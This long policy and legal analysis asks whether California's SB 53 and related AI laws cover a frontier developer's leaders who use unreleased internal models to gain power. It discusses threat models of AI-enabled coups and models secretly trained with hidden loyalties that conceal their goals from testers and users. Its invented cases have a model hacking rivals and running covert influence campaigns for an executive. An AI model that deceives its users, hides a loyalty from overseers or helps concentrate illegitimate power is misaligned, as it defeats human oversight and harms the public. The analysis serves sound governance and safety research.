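# Do AI risk-management laws cover a developer that uses its own unreleased models to gain power?

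## How leaders of an AI company could gain power through models they have not released

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. They usually have a working model for weeks or months before customers can use it, and their own staff use it during that time. Some models are never sold. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these developers to manage the most serious risks of their models, and the European Union's AI Act, together with a voluntary Code of Practice, sets similar duties. It is less clear whether any of these laws would apply if a developer's leaders used their exclusive access to unreleased models to gain economic or political dominance.

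Internal use is a company's use of a model it developed, whether or not it ever releases that model. Much of the literature calls this internal deployment. An unreleased model is a working model that nobody outside its developer can access, apart from a few testers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes the two because a definition limited to models used only internally would leave out many important cases. For example, a company may keep using a released model in-house with permissions that no customer has. Leadership means the executives, directors or controlling owners who can decide how a developer uses its models. Power accumulation means gaining, lawfully or unlawfully, economic or political dominance that others can no longer effectively check.

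### What companies do with their models in-house

Most internal use is routine. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* lists uses such as AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, testing other models, safety research and maintaining computing infrastructure. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that human resources and legal departments may also use the models. *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Drew, June 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its Claude models were writing 80% of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

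METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had the best outside view of this work. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main findings. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were doing significant engineering work at the companies. When progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were markedly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A bid for power would rely on those skills, so the weakness is somewhat reassuring, but METR studied models from February and March 2026, and the leading models have become considerably more capable since.

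*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the models that AI companies' staff use often differ from the ones customers get. Public versions are trained to refuse harmful requests and have content filters and usage limits. Internally, companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because these are more useful for research. Customers reach a model through a metered and logged interface, while employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to other systems, let it change code or have it start training another model.

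Sometimes a model's public version differs from its limited-access version only in its safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. According to Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and test results, Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. When a customer asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking or chemistry, it passes the request to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Whoever controls the underlying model decides which version each person gets, including themselves.

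Misuse of an unreleased model is also harder to notice. Users complain about a released product, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors watch it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Even insiders can miss problems for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

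That was a mistake, and the company reported it. It has also widened its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Controls against accidents are of limited use against an executive who acts on purpose and can order the controls removed.

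### How far ahead the internal models run

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, developers usually use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. The paper's example is Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Because of those abilities, Anthropic then gave it only to selected partners. The general public got a model of that class on 9 June, about fifteen weeks after the internal use began. Anthropic's staff already relied on Mythos Preview by April. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes the company using it quite broadly, often with wider permissions and less human involvement than earlier models had.

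In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reviews the company's figures, which put Model 2 only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best models' scores rise by 14 points a year on its own index, so the lead comes to five or six weeks if the two scales are alike. Model 2's lead was much larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

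Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic deliberately left out general skills that Model 2 did not need. If so, a model can look ordinary by public measures and still be well ahead at the work its owners care about. But Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them.

By November the gap between unreleased and public models had apparently grown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. A Chinese account of her story, IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告* (2026), adds that both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The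 sources are anonymous, but one of the results is public. An unreleased research version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician find the line of argument for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which leading mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

A company may hold a model back out of caution or to gain an advantage. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company which automates its own research pulls further ahead of its competitors, and so has a growing reason to release less. They expect more and more systems to be used only inside the company. In the very small sample of researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. Participants also saw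 pressure towards release from the need for revenue, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting.

### The argument that AI could let a few people seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how such an advantage might become political power. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. They argue that AI would remove the need for this cooperation if it surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could also control robots. A very small group or a single person could then stage a coup, even in an established democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI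 projects are the most likely to attempt one.

They name three risk factors. The most familiar is an AI workforce loyal to the head of an institution, which can arise without anyone plotting it. In one of their scenarios, an AI project builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want further ethical limits, but management rejects these on the grounds that they would harm productivity. The AI workforce will then carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, including orders that prepare for a later seizure of power.

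A hidden loyalty is a concealed disposition, deliberately trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty and compares such a model to a spy, who appears to serve the institution while working for someone else. It differs from the loyalty of an openly loyal workforce because it is concealed, and from ordinary misalignment, where a model ends up with aims that nobody chose, because it is intended. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their true goals until they can act on them. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI project the most probable beneficiary. It worries most about a project that has already replaced its staff with AI, because few humans would be left to notice and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next.

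The remaining factor is exclusive access to capabilities. A company can have it by being far ahead of its competitors, and a few people within a company can have it when their colleagues lack access. Many employees can use their company's strongest models today. As models become more dangerous, companies will restrict access, but those restrictions may not apply to a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. If AI then takes over the research, fewer employees will need access.

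Exclusive access is the danger that bears most directly on unreleased models, because it doesn't require anyone outside the company to adopt them. Loyal AI workforces and hidden loyalties threaten a state only once its army or ministries rely on the models. Exclusive access also makes these other dangers worse, since an executive with sole access to the best research model could plant a loyalty that no one else has the means to find.

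Forethought focuses on coups, which are only one way to accumulate power. A company might become so rich and well placed that no one could check it, without trying to take over any part of the government. Stix and colleagues come closer to this possibility when they describe power building up undetected inside a company and later disrupting democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

### Doubts about the argument

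"AI-Enabled Coups" acknowledges that each risk factor it describes depends on capabilities well beyond those of April 2025, when it was written. But it notes that many researchers and industry leaders think it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years of that date. It also argues that once AI speeds up AI research, the relevant abilities might arrive close together, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. That is a good reason to prepare, though it does not make the forecast true. Since then, AI has improved very quickly at mathematics, while METR still found agents weak at strategy and stealth in early 2026. However, only the coup itself requires AI that can replace an army. Making money with a better model, or using one to break into computers, requires much less capable AI.

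Competition is a stronger reason to doubt that leaders could gain power this way, because if several companies have similar models, none has exclusive access for long. GPT-4 topped Epoch's capabilities index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The June issue (2026) put open-weight models, which anyone can download, only four months behind the best closed models. Forethought expects the number of leading companies to shrink as training runs come to cost more than a billion dollars, as the first company to automate research pulls ahead, or as governments merge projects. It adds that a lead of a few months could be enormous once progress accelerates, and that executives could still do serious harm even if several companies were equally advanced. Epoch's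 figures cannot settle the question because they track models from their release dates, so they do not capture a lead that a company holds through unreleased models.

Armies and governments will test what they buy, and the paper acknowledges that the deception researchers can train into models today is basic and easy to discover. It also says that giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing would currently be very difficult, but warns that this may change. Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and they may lack the access to training data and the model's internal workings that they need to detect a hidden loyalty. If the company's internal models already had that loyalty, they could put great effort into getting the product through its tests. Detection will improve too, and the paper does not claim to know whether it will improve faster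 than concealment.

Finally, a leader determined to gain power could remove the company's safeguards. Forethought calls this a real risk but still recommends many measures, including audits and shared access. It argues that leaders cannot remove some of them, such as government oversight, on their own. Others become harder to abolish once people are used to them and understand their purpose. And some leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity.

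### The legal question

Laws on frontier AI make the developer responsible for managing the risk. Maheshwari and colleagues summarise the duties under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice: the company must make and carry out a plan for the risks of internal use, and report on its safeguards and the remaining risk. This makes sense when the danger is a thief, a careless employee or a model that behaves in ways nobody wanted, because the company has its own reasons to prevent these. It makes much less sense when the danger is the company's leaders, because the plan would have to restrain the same people who approve it and decide which risks it includes. METR's assessment dealt with agents that run without human knowledge or permission, whereas these agents would have the leaders' permission. Kwon and Casper found gaps in how these laws treat internal use of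 any kind, and leaders seeking power would have good reason to exploit them. Whether the laws reach such leaders depends on how each law defines risk, which acts trigger its duties, and who besides the leadership is informed.

### Four invented cases

The following cases are hypothetical, and there is no evidence that any company has done these things. In each, the developer is large enough and its model powerful enough to meet the laws' size thresholds, so whether the laws cover the case depends on what the company's leaders do.

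In the MARKET scenario, a developer's leaders withhold their best model for a year and, without breaking any law, use it to trade on financial markets and enter other industries. The company earns $20 billion. The hardest assumption to meet is that the model keeps its lead for a year, since no publicly visible lead has lasted that long since GPT-4's. One developer already keeps a stronger model, Model 2, in-house for its own work and has no plan to release it.

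In the hacking case, a chief executive orders a model to break into the computer systems of rival companies and public officials. He approves each step, and the model does only what he tells it to do. The attacks cause $1.5 billion in property loss. Of the four cases, this one is technically the closest to what models can already do. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first language model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. According to the July issue of *The Epoch Brief*, 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

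Leaders could gain political influence by having a model run a covert campaign to install officials who are friendly to the company. In this scenario, nobody is hurt and no property is lost. A model may not yet be able to do this unaided. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that in a test on harmful influence campaigns, the helpful-only version stayed well below the ability needed to run such an operation autonomously. The finished version refused the tasks, but its refusals would not stop leaders who can use the helpful-only version. They would still have to wait for a more capable model or supply some of the skill themselves.

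In the hidden loyalty case, an executive has the company's next model secretly trained to favour him. The company then sells the model to government, and the officials who buy it believe it is an ordinary product. The case ends at the sale, so the model has not yet acted on the loyalty and may never do so. This is the only one of the four cases in which the model leaves the company.

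## SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and a model that does what its developer orders

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The act requires large AI developers to plan for, assess and report risks from their models, including risks from internal use, but only risks that meet its definition of "catastrophic". These duties cover the danger that a company's leaders will use a model to gain power only if that danger meets the definition.

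SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mostly does not fit a model that does what its developer orders. The definition covers a developer's in-house use of its own models, but a risk counts only if the model does one of the things the definition lists. Apart from helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, these are things a model does without a human in charge. A leader who directs the model closely is therefore less likely to come under the definition than one who leaves it to run on its own.

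### What the definition covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so "use" must mean something else, most naturally the developer's own use. The act also includes "internal use" in its list of what a developer must plan for. It makes no exception for executives, directors or owners. A company can use a model only through people, so the company is using the model when its chief executive runs it on company business, just as it is when an engineer does. Because the definition concerns risks, it can apply before anyone suffers harm.

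The possible harm must be large: either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. Property can be intangible, so stolen trade secrets might count, although it is debatable whether a firm has lost a secret that someone has only copied. A separate provision excludes any loss in the value of equity, so a $3 billion fall in the value of a hacked company's shares would not count. The attacker's gains don't count either, because a gain is not damage. All the harm must also come from a single incident, which the act does not define. It is therefore unclear whether ten break-ins that cost $150 million each would count as one incident and exceed the threshold.

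In that incident the model must do at least one of the things in paragraphs (A), (B) and (C). Paragraph (A), the weapons clause, covers expert-level assistance in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Assistance implies a person who receives it, so the clause applies even when the model is following orders. It would apply, for example, if an executive asked an internal model without safeguards to design a pathogen. The act excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, but that exclusion would not cover help that only the company's best model can give.

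Paragraph (B), the crime clause, covers a model that carries out a cyberattack, or that does something which would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. In either case, the model must act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On the natural reading, any one of these three kinds of human involvement takes the conduct outside the clause if it is meaningful. The comparison with a human offender also suggests that the drafters had in mind cases without one, unlike a case where a chief executive uses a model as a tool to break into a rival's network.

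Paragraph (C), the control clause, covers a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The act does not define "evading", "control" or "user". Obvious examples are a model that copies itself to computers outside the company or disables its monitoring software. A model that carries out its developer's orders is not evading the developer's control, however harmful the orders are.

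Only the weapons clause clearly covers an obedient model. The crime and control clauses both presuppose that humans have lost or given up some control, so the more control a leader has over the model, the weaker the case for applying them. This obedient-model problem would matter less if power accumulation usually involved biological or nuclear weapons, but none of the four invented cases involves them.

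### How the law came to require autonomy

Published summaries describe the crime clause the same way. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens it to "Autonomous cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, or theft". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer by the forum writer tlevin, calls it "autonomous crime". The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes attacks or serious crimes that an AI system causes "without meaningful human oversight". Kwon and Casper describe the act as a whole as targeting "loss of human control". Applying these general descriptions to a company's leaders requires an inference, though a small one.

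An earlier version of the bill did cover models that follow their developer's orders. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version in which the harm had to involve a "dangerous capability". The ability to "Conduct or assist in a cyberattack" qualified, with no condition about human oversight. Other crimes, including every serious or violent felony, counted if committed with "limited human intervention". The harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, a hacking campaign would have fallen well within the definition even if a chief executive approved each step, and ten linked break-ins would have counted together.

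By September the wording had changed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists how the legislature had narrowed the bill "To address opposition concerns". One change was "Narrowing and refining various definitions", which included moving the dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. The analysis does not explain why assisted cyberattacks were removed. A plausible reason is that "assist" would have covered every outside hacker who got useful help from a chatbot, and legislators may not have considered company leaders at all. Even so, the removal weakens any broad reading of the definition, because courts are usually reluctant to put back into a statute what the legislature took out.

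A policy argument also supported concentrating on autonomy. A working group appointed by the governor had advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning dangers beyond those already known from older technology. In both analyses, the committee argued that frontier models can operate "with minimal or no human prompting" and so could commit crimes or evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not. On this view, a crime that a human plans and supervises is a familiar problem even if it involves a new tool, and criminal law already deals with it.

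That is a reasonable way to decide what each statute covers, but it doesn't account for Forethought's point that AI can replace the people who might have refused to help. An executive's close supervision doesn't make an attack without human accomplices less dangerous, and may make it more likely to succeed.

The committee knew that people in control of AI might abuse it. Its September analysis quotes a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which warns that "Those in control of powerful systems may use them to suppress dissent", spread propaganda and otherwise advance their own goals. The committee put this warning under systemic risks, together with job losses and the concentration of the market in a few companies. That heading comes from the International AI Safety Report, which sorts the dangers of frontier models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic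 risks. In the enacted law's opening findings, the California Legislature mentions catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" but not systemic risks. This suggests that abuse by a developer's own leaders belonged to a category lawmakers were not trying to cover, though it does not prove that they deliberately excluded it.

### The four cases under the definition

The hacking case appears twice in the table because the result depends on how closely the chief executive supervises the model.

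| Case | Is the possible harm large enough? | What the model does | Is it a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No | Trades and competes lawfully, as ordered | No |
| Hacking, with approval of each step | Yes, if the attacks are one incident | Attacks under close direction | Probably not |
| Hacking, with one order and no supervision | Yes, if the attacks are one incident | Attacks on its own | Yes |
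| Political campaign | No | Persuades and deceives, as ordered | No |
| Hidden loyalty | Depends on what the buyer uses it for | Could secretly serve the executive against its users | Arguable |

The market case meets no part of the definition. The $20 billion is the company's profit, not damage to anyone's property. Competitors may lose customers and much of their share value, but these losses are gradual and lawful, and the act excludes lost share value. Even if the model chose every trade itself, the case would not qualify, because lawful trading is not a listed crime. Insider dealing and market manipulation are not listed either, although a fraud that amounted to theft by false pretence could come under the crime clause if the model committed it unsupervised.

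The political campaign also falls outside the act's definition, whether or not anyone controls the model, because it injures nobody and causes no loss of property. The list of crimes omits bribery and election offences. It does include extortion, so a model that blackmailed legislators without supervision would meet that part of the crime clause, but the required harm would still be missing. A company could install friendly officials across a whole state government without creating a catastrophic risk in the act's sense.

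The hacking case falls outside the definition because the model is obedient. The $1.5 billion loss is above the threshold if the attacks count as one incident and the loss is more than a fall in share prices. But the crime clause does not apply, because the chief executive approves every step, which on an ordinary reading is oversight, intervention and supervision. The control clause does not apply either, because the model does only what he tells it to do.

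If the executive instead names the targets on Monday, leaves the model to choose its methods and looks at the results on Friday, the crime clause probably applies. He could object that his original order was a human intervention, but somebody gives almost every model its task, so the clause would hardly ever apply if the first instruction were enough. The same attacks, with the same victims and losses, therefore fall under the definition only if the executive leaves the model unsupervised.

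Many real attacks would fall between these versions. A model might propose hundreds of actions an hour, in code the executive cannot read, while he clicks to approve them. The word "meaningful" could bring such an attack under the definition, because it is hard to call his approval meaningful if he does not understand what he is approving. This is probably the best available argument for covering a supervised attack, but it would not work if the executive had technical skill or a willing engineer to help him.

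The definition is also forward-looking, so if a model could carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack unsupervised, the developer may have to treat this as a catastrophic risk whatever its chief executive is doing. If he cannot switch off the logs and monitoring set up to manage that risk, they could expose his own attacks. But attacks he supervises would still not count as that risk coming true, which matters for the duty to report incidents.

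The hidden loyalty case is the most likely to fall under the control clause, because the clause covers evading the control of a "user" as well as that of the developer. The officials who work with the model are its users. If it secretly served an executive against them, it would be evading their control in a fairly ordinary sense. The case ends before the model has acted on its loyalty, but a foreseeable risk is enough.

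"Evading" seems a fair word here because these officials don't know that the model serves someone else. Every commercial model puts its developer's rules above its customers' wishes, and nobody calls it evading the user's control when the model refuses a request. But those customers know, at least roughly, that such limits exist. A court could still decide that "evading" refers to a model escaping from people and not to a model serving the wrong person.

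The amount of harm the definition requires is a bigger obstacle. A disloyal act could plausibly kill more than 50 people in one incident if the government uses the model to help run a power grid or direct weapons. But if a ministry uses it to draft policy and choose between candidates for senior posts, the model's loyalty to its developer could shift a great deal of power without injuring anyone, and the definition would not apply. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, but a model that deceived a federal agency would hardly be carrying out that agency's lawful activity.

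### Could a court read the definition more widely?

The arguments in this part are based on the text of SB 53 and general legal principles, not on a published analysis of the act. Under each argument, the definition would cover at least some of what a developer's leaders might do with an obedient model.

The crime clause could cover the hacking case even when an executive approves every step, if one executive's private direction is not "meaningful" oversight. Oversight normally means a check on what a system does, and the legislature clearly has safeguards in mind when it refers elsewhere to a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". An executive who secretly directs a crime provides no safeguard. But the clause also contains the words "intervention" and "supervision", which describe human involvement without implying that it is benign, as when a gang leader supervises a robbery. The clause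 also refers only to human oversight, not to oversight by the company or by someone independent of the crime. A court would have to add such a condition itself, in a provision that the legislature had just narrowed.

Another argument is that a model may be evading its developer's control even while it obeys an executive, if it serves him against the company's interests. The act defines a frontier developer as the "person" who trained the model, and at the leading developers that legal person is the company, not its chief executive. Even a controlling owner is at most an "affiliate" of the developer, a category the act uses only to add up revenue. Other parts of the act fit this reading, since lawmakers evidently accepted that insiders can act against the developer. Developers must describe how they protect unreleased models from unauthorised changes by "internal or external parties", and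 the whistleblower chapter keeps complaints about an officer away from that officer.

Whether the argument works depends on when the law treats an officer's acts as the company's own. Companies act only through people, so the law generally attributes to a company what its officers do within their authority or in the course of its business, including much of their wrongdoing. Courts make an exception, called the adverse interest exception, when an officer acts entirely for himself and against the company. The exception usually doesn't apply if the company also benefits, and it may not apply if the officer dominates the company so completely that nobody independent is left for him to deceive. Courts developed these rules mainly to decide who bears the loss from fraud and other wrongdoing, and the rules may not fully fit the question of who controls a model.

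In the hacking case, the rules favour the chief executive. Breaking into rivals' systems benefits the company, so his orders are likely to count as the company's, which would mean the model stayed under its developer's control. The argument that the model escaped that control is stronger in the hidden loyalty case, because the executive deceives his own company and makes it sell a compromised product. But if he also controls the board and most of the voting shares, a court might still treat his will as the company's. The argument is therefore weakest against the leaders with the fewest checks on them, who are also the most dangerous.

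Treating the executive as separate from the company creates a further difficulty. The definition begins with what a frontier developer does with its model. If the executive's acts are not the company's, his use of the model is not the developer's "use", and the argument that brings him under the control clause might remove him from the definition altogether. This difficulty can probably be avoided, because the opening words also cover development and storage. The company developed and stored the model he misused, and the act requires only that this contribute materially to the harm.

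Even then, the model itself has to do the evading. When a thief drives off in someone's car, the car has not evaded its owner's control. An obedient model used by a disloyal executive is much like the car. A model that has learned to hide its loyalty to the executive from the company's testers is different, because its own behaviour helps defeat the company's control.

The California Legislature also instructed courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". This should help where the wording is open, for instance on whether a series of linked break-ins is a single incident, or whether hurried approvals are meaningful oversight. It helps much less where the facts do not meet a condition in the text. The stated purposes are also fairly modest: to create more transparency and to alert policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems. Policymakers would certainly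 want to know about a secret bid for power, but the legislature chose to pursue those purposes through a definition with specific limits. A court might also hesitate to stretch that definition because companies face civil penalties for breaking the rules that depend on it.

Finally, the findings refer to "malicious uses" of AI and give AI-enabled hacking as an example, which sounds more like a person using a model than a model acting alone. But findings explain why a legislature acted and do not normally override a definition. The narrow reading also covers some malicious uses, such as when people seek help with weapons or release a model to attack without supervision. The drafting history weakens the argument further, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was already working with the same phrase and example in July, when the bill still covered assisted cyberattacks.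 The finding may be left over from that wider version.

Developers can assess more than the definition requires. The guide to internal-use risk reports by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues treats misuse by insiders as one of the two main threats from internal models, alongside models that misbehave on their own. This misuse includes large-scale cyberattacks by people within AI companies, whether or not the model acts alone. The guide openly goes beyond the legal minimum and justifies its recommendations on insiders on safety grounds, so it isn't evidence that the law already requires developers to assess this threat.

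The guide may also leave out some of the people who control a developer. It defines insiders as employees or contractors with privileged access, which usually covers a chief executive but may not cover a controlling owner or an outside director. The evidence it recommends includes staff vetting, records of security violations, access controls and monitoring, all of which the leadership normally oversees. A developer could extend these checks to its own directors and owners, but SB 53's definition does not require it to consider what they might do with a model that obeys them.

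## What SB 53 requires a developer to do about internal use

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The company must also send the state of California summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, report critical safety incidents, and publish a report on each new frontier model it releases. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

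Most of these duties apply only to catastrophic risk, which rarely includes a leader's use of a model that follows their instructions. Even when it does, the company's leaders control nearly every step of compliance, including approving the plan, choosing what to assess and deciding what to tell the state.

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how AI laws treat internal use, and SB 53 has all of them. The laws do not make clear which internal uses they cover. They require checks on models at set times, although a company can change an internal model every day. And regulators have no independent way to learn which internal models exist or what they can do. A well-meaning company might make up for these gaps by doing more than the law requires, but leaders who wanted to hide something would not.

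| Document | When it is due | Who sees it | Does it cover a model used only in-house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public, with redactions | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), in confidence | Yes |
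| Transparency report | When the company deploys a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions | No |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | OES, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police | Yes |

### What the framework must describe

Most of the other duties depend on the developer's safety plan, called the frontier AI framework. SB 53 requires the plan to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside assessors. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, describes the requirement as adopting a safety plan of your choice and being honest about it, according to *OpenAI disputes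 watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

Several of the ten subjects concern internal use. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or to "use it extensively internally". The act does not define "extensively", which Kwon and Casper point out could refer to how long or how much staff use the model, how closely it is integrated with other systems, or how much the company relies on the results. OES cannot easily clarify the term, because the only regulations the act expressly lets it adopt concern federal substitutes for California's incident reporting.

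A model that one executive keeps to himself is, on several of these measures, in less extensive use than one that every engineer works with. Yet exclusive access is one of the dangers Forethought describes. A leader who restricted a model to a few people would reduce both the number of witnesses and the chance that the company has to review the risk. In the market case, by contrast, a year of trading and competing across several industries would be extensive use on any reading. The company would have to follow its review procedure, but its reviewers would be looking for catastrophic risk and could honestly find none.

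The framework must also describe how the company protects the weights of its unreleased models (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. This requirement does not cover how a model is used. An executive could run a model to trade, hack or influence politics without changing or moving its weights.

In the hidden loyalty case the executive does change the weights, so the outcome depends on whether he had authority to change them. The act does not say who can grant that authority. If company rules require the security team to approve every training run and he bypasses the team, the change is unauthorised even though he outranks everyone on it. If the rules let the chief executive approve any training run, his secret training is arguably authorised. The company's leaders write these rules, so they can decide in advance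 whether such training is authorised.

The framework must also cover the company's internal governance, meaning the practices that ensure it carries out the rest of the framework. The act does not require an independent board committee or a safety officer who can overrule management, so a company could let its chief executive decide every disputed case.

Finally, the framework must cover how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". That example doesn't cover an executive who orders staff to switch off the monitoring. Such an order would breach the framework only if the company had promised in it to keep the monitoring on.

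A framework can become outdated quickly, because the company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then trains further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may have quite different abilities, but if each change was minor by the company's own criteria, none required a disclosure. An executive could similarly add a hidden loyalty without triggering a disclosure, in one of many small training runs after the latest assessment.

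### What the state and the public learn

The company must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. This wording sets no minimum number of assessments, so a company that made none would have nothing to send. It would probably breach another part of the act, though, because its framework must describe how it assesses this risk and it must do what the framework describes. Leaders therefore cannot easily avoid assessments altogether, but they can still decide how often to make them, who carries them out and which uses they cover. For example, an assessment could cover how engineers use a model without mentioning how the chief executive uses it.

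OES receives the summary without the test results, methods or logs behind it. Kwon and Casper note that the office cannot independently check what the company tells it, and compare this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in. The act requires OES to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. It also lets OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the provision does not mention the summaries. If a summary contained something odd, few officials would see it, and it is unclear whether they could share it.

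Late amendments to the bill took risk assessments for internal models out of the public disclosure rules and replaced them with confidential summaries, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed account of an unreleased model's dangerous abilities could help attackers. But secrecy also prevents former employees, competitors and researchers from noticing what an assessment leaves out.

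*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the act for having no systematic way to verify compliance. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. These are poor sources of information when only a few people inside a company know how it uses its models. SB 53 also does not require developers to register with the state. The leading developers are all well known today, so this would matter more if a company built a frontier model purely for its own use and never sold a product.

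SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model, and giving outside testers access doesn't count as deployment. In the market case, the company could use its best model for a year without publishing anything about it. The rule also didn't require Anthropic to publish a report on its in-house Model 2.

The hidden loyalty case is different because the company sells the model, so it must publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If the staff who write the report don't know about the loyalty, the report will be wrong, but they won't have meant to mislead anyone.

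SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the company manages it, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the hidden loyalty case, the exemption would probably cover statements by honest staff. It might still fail if a court treated the executive's knowledge as the company's, which again depends on when the law attributes an officer's conduct to his company.

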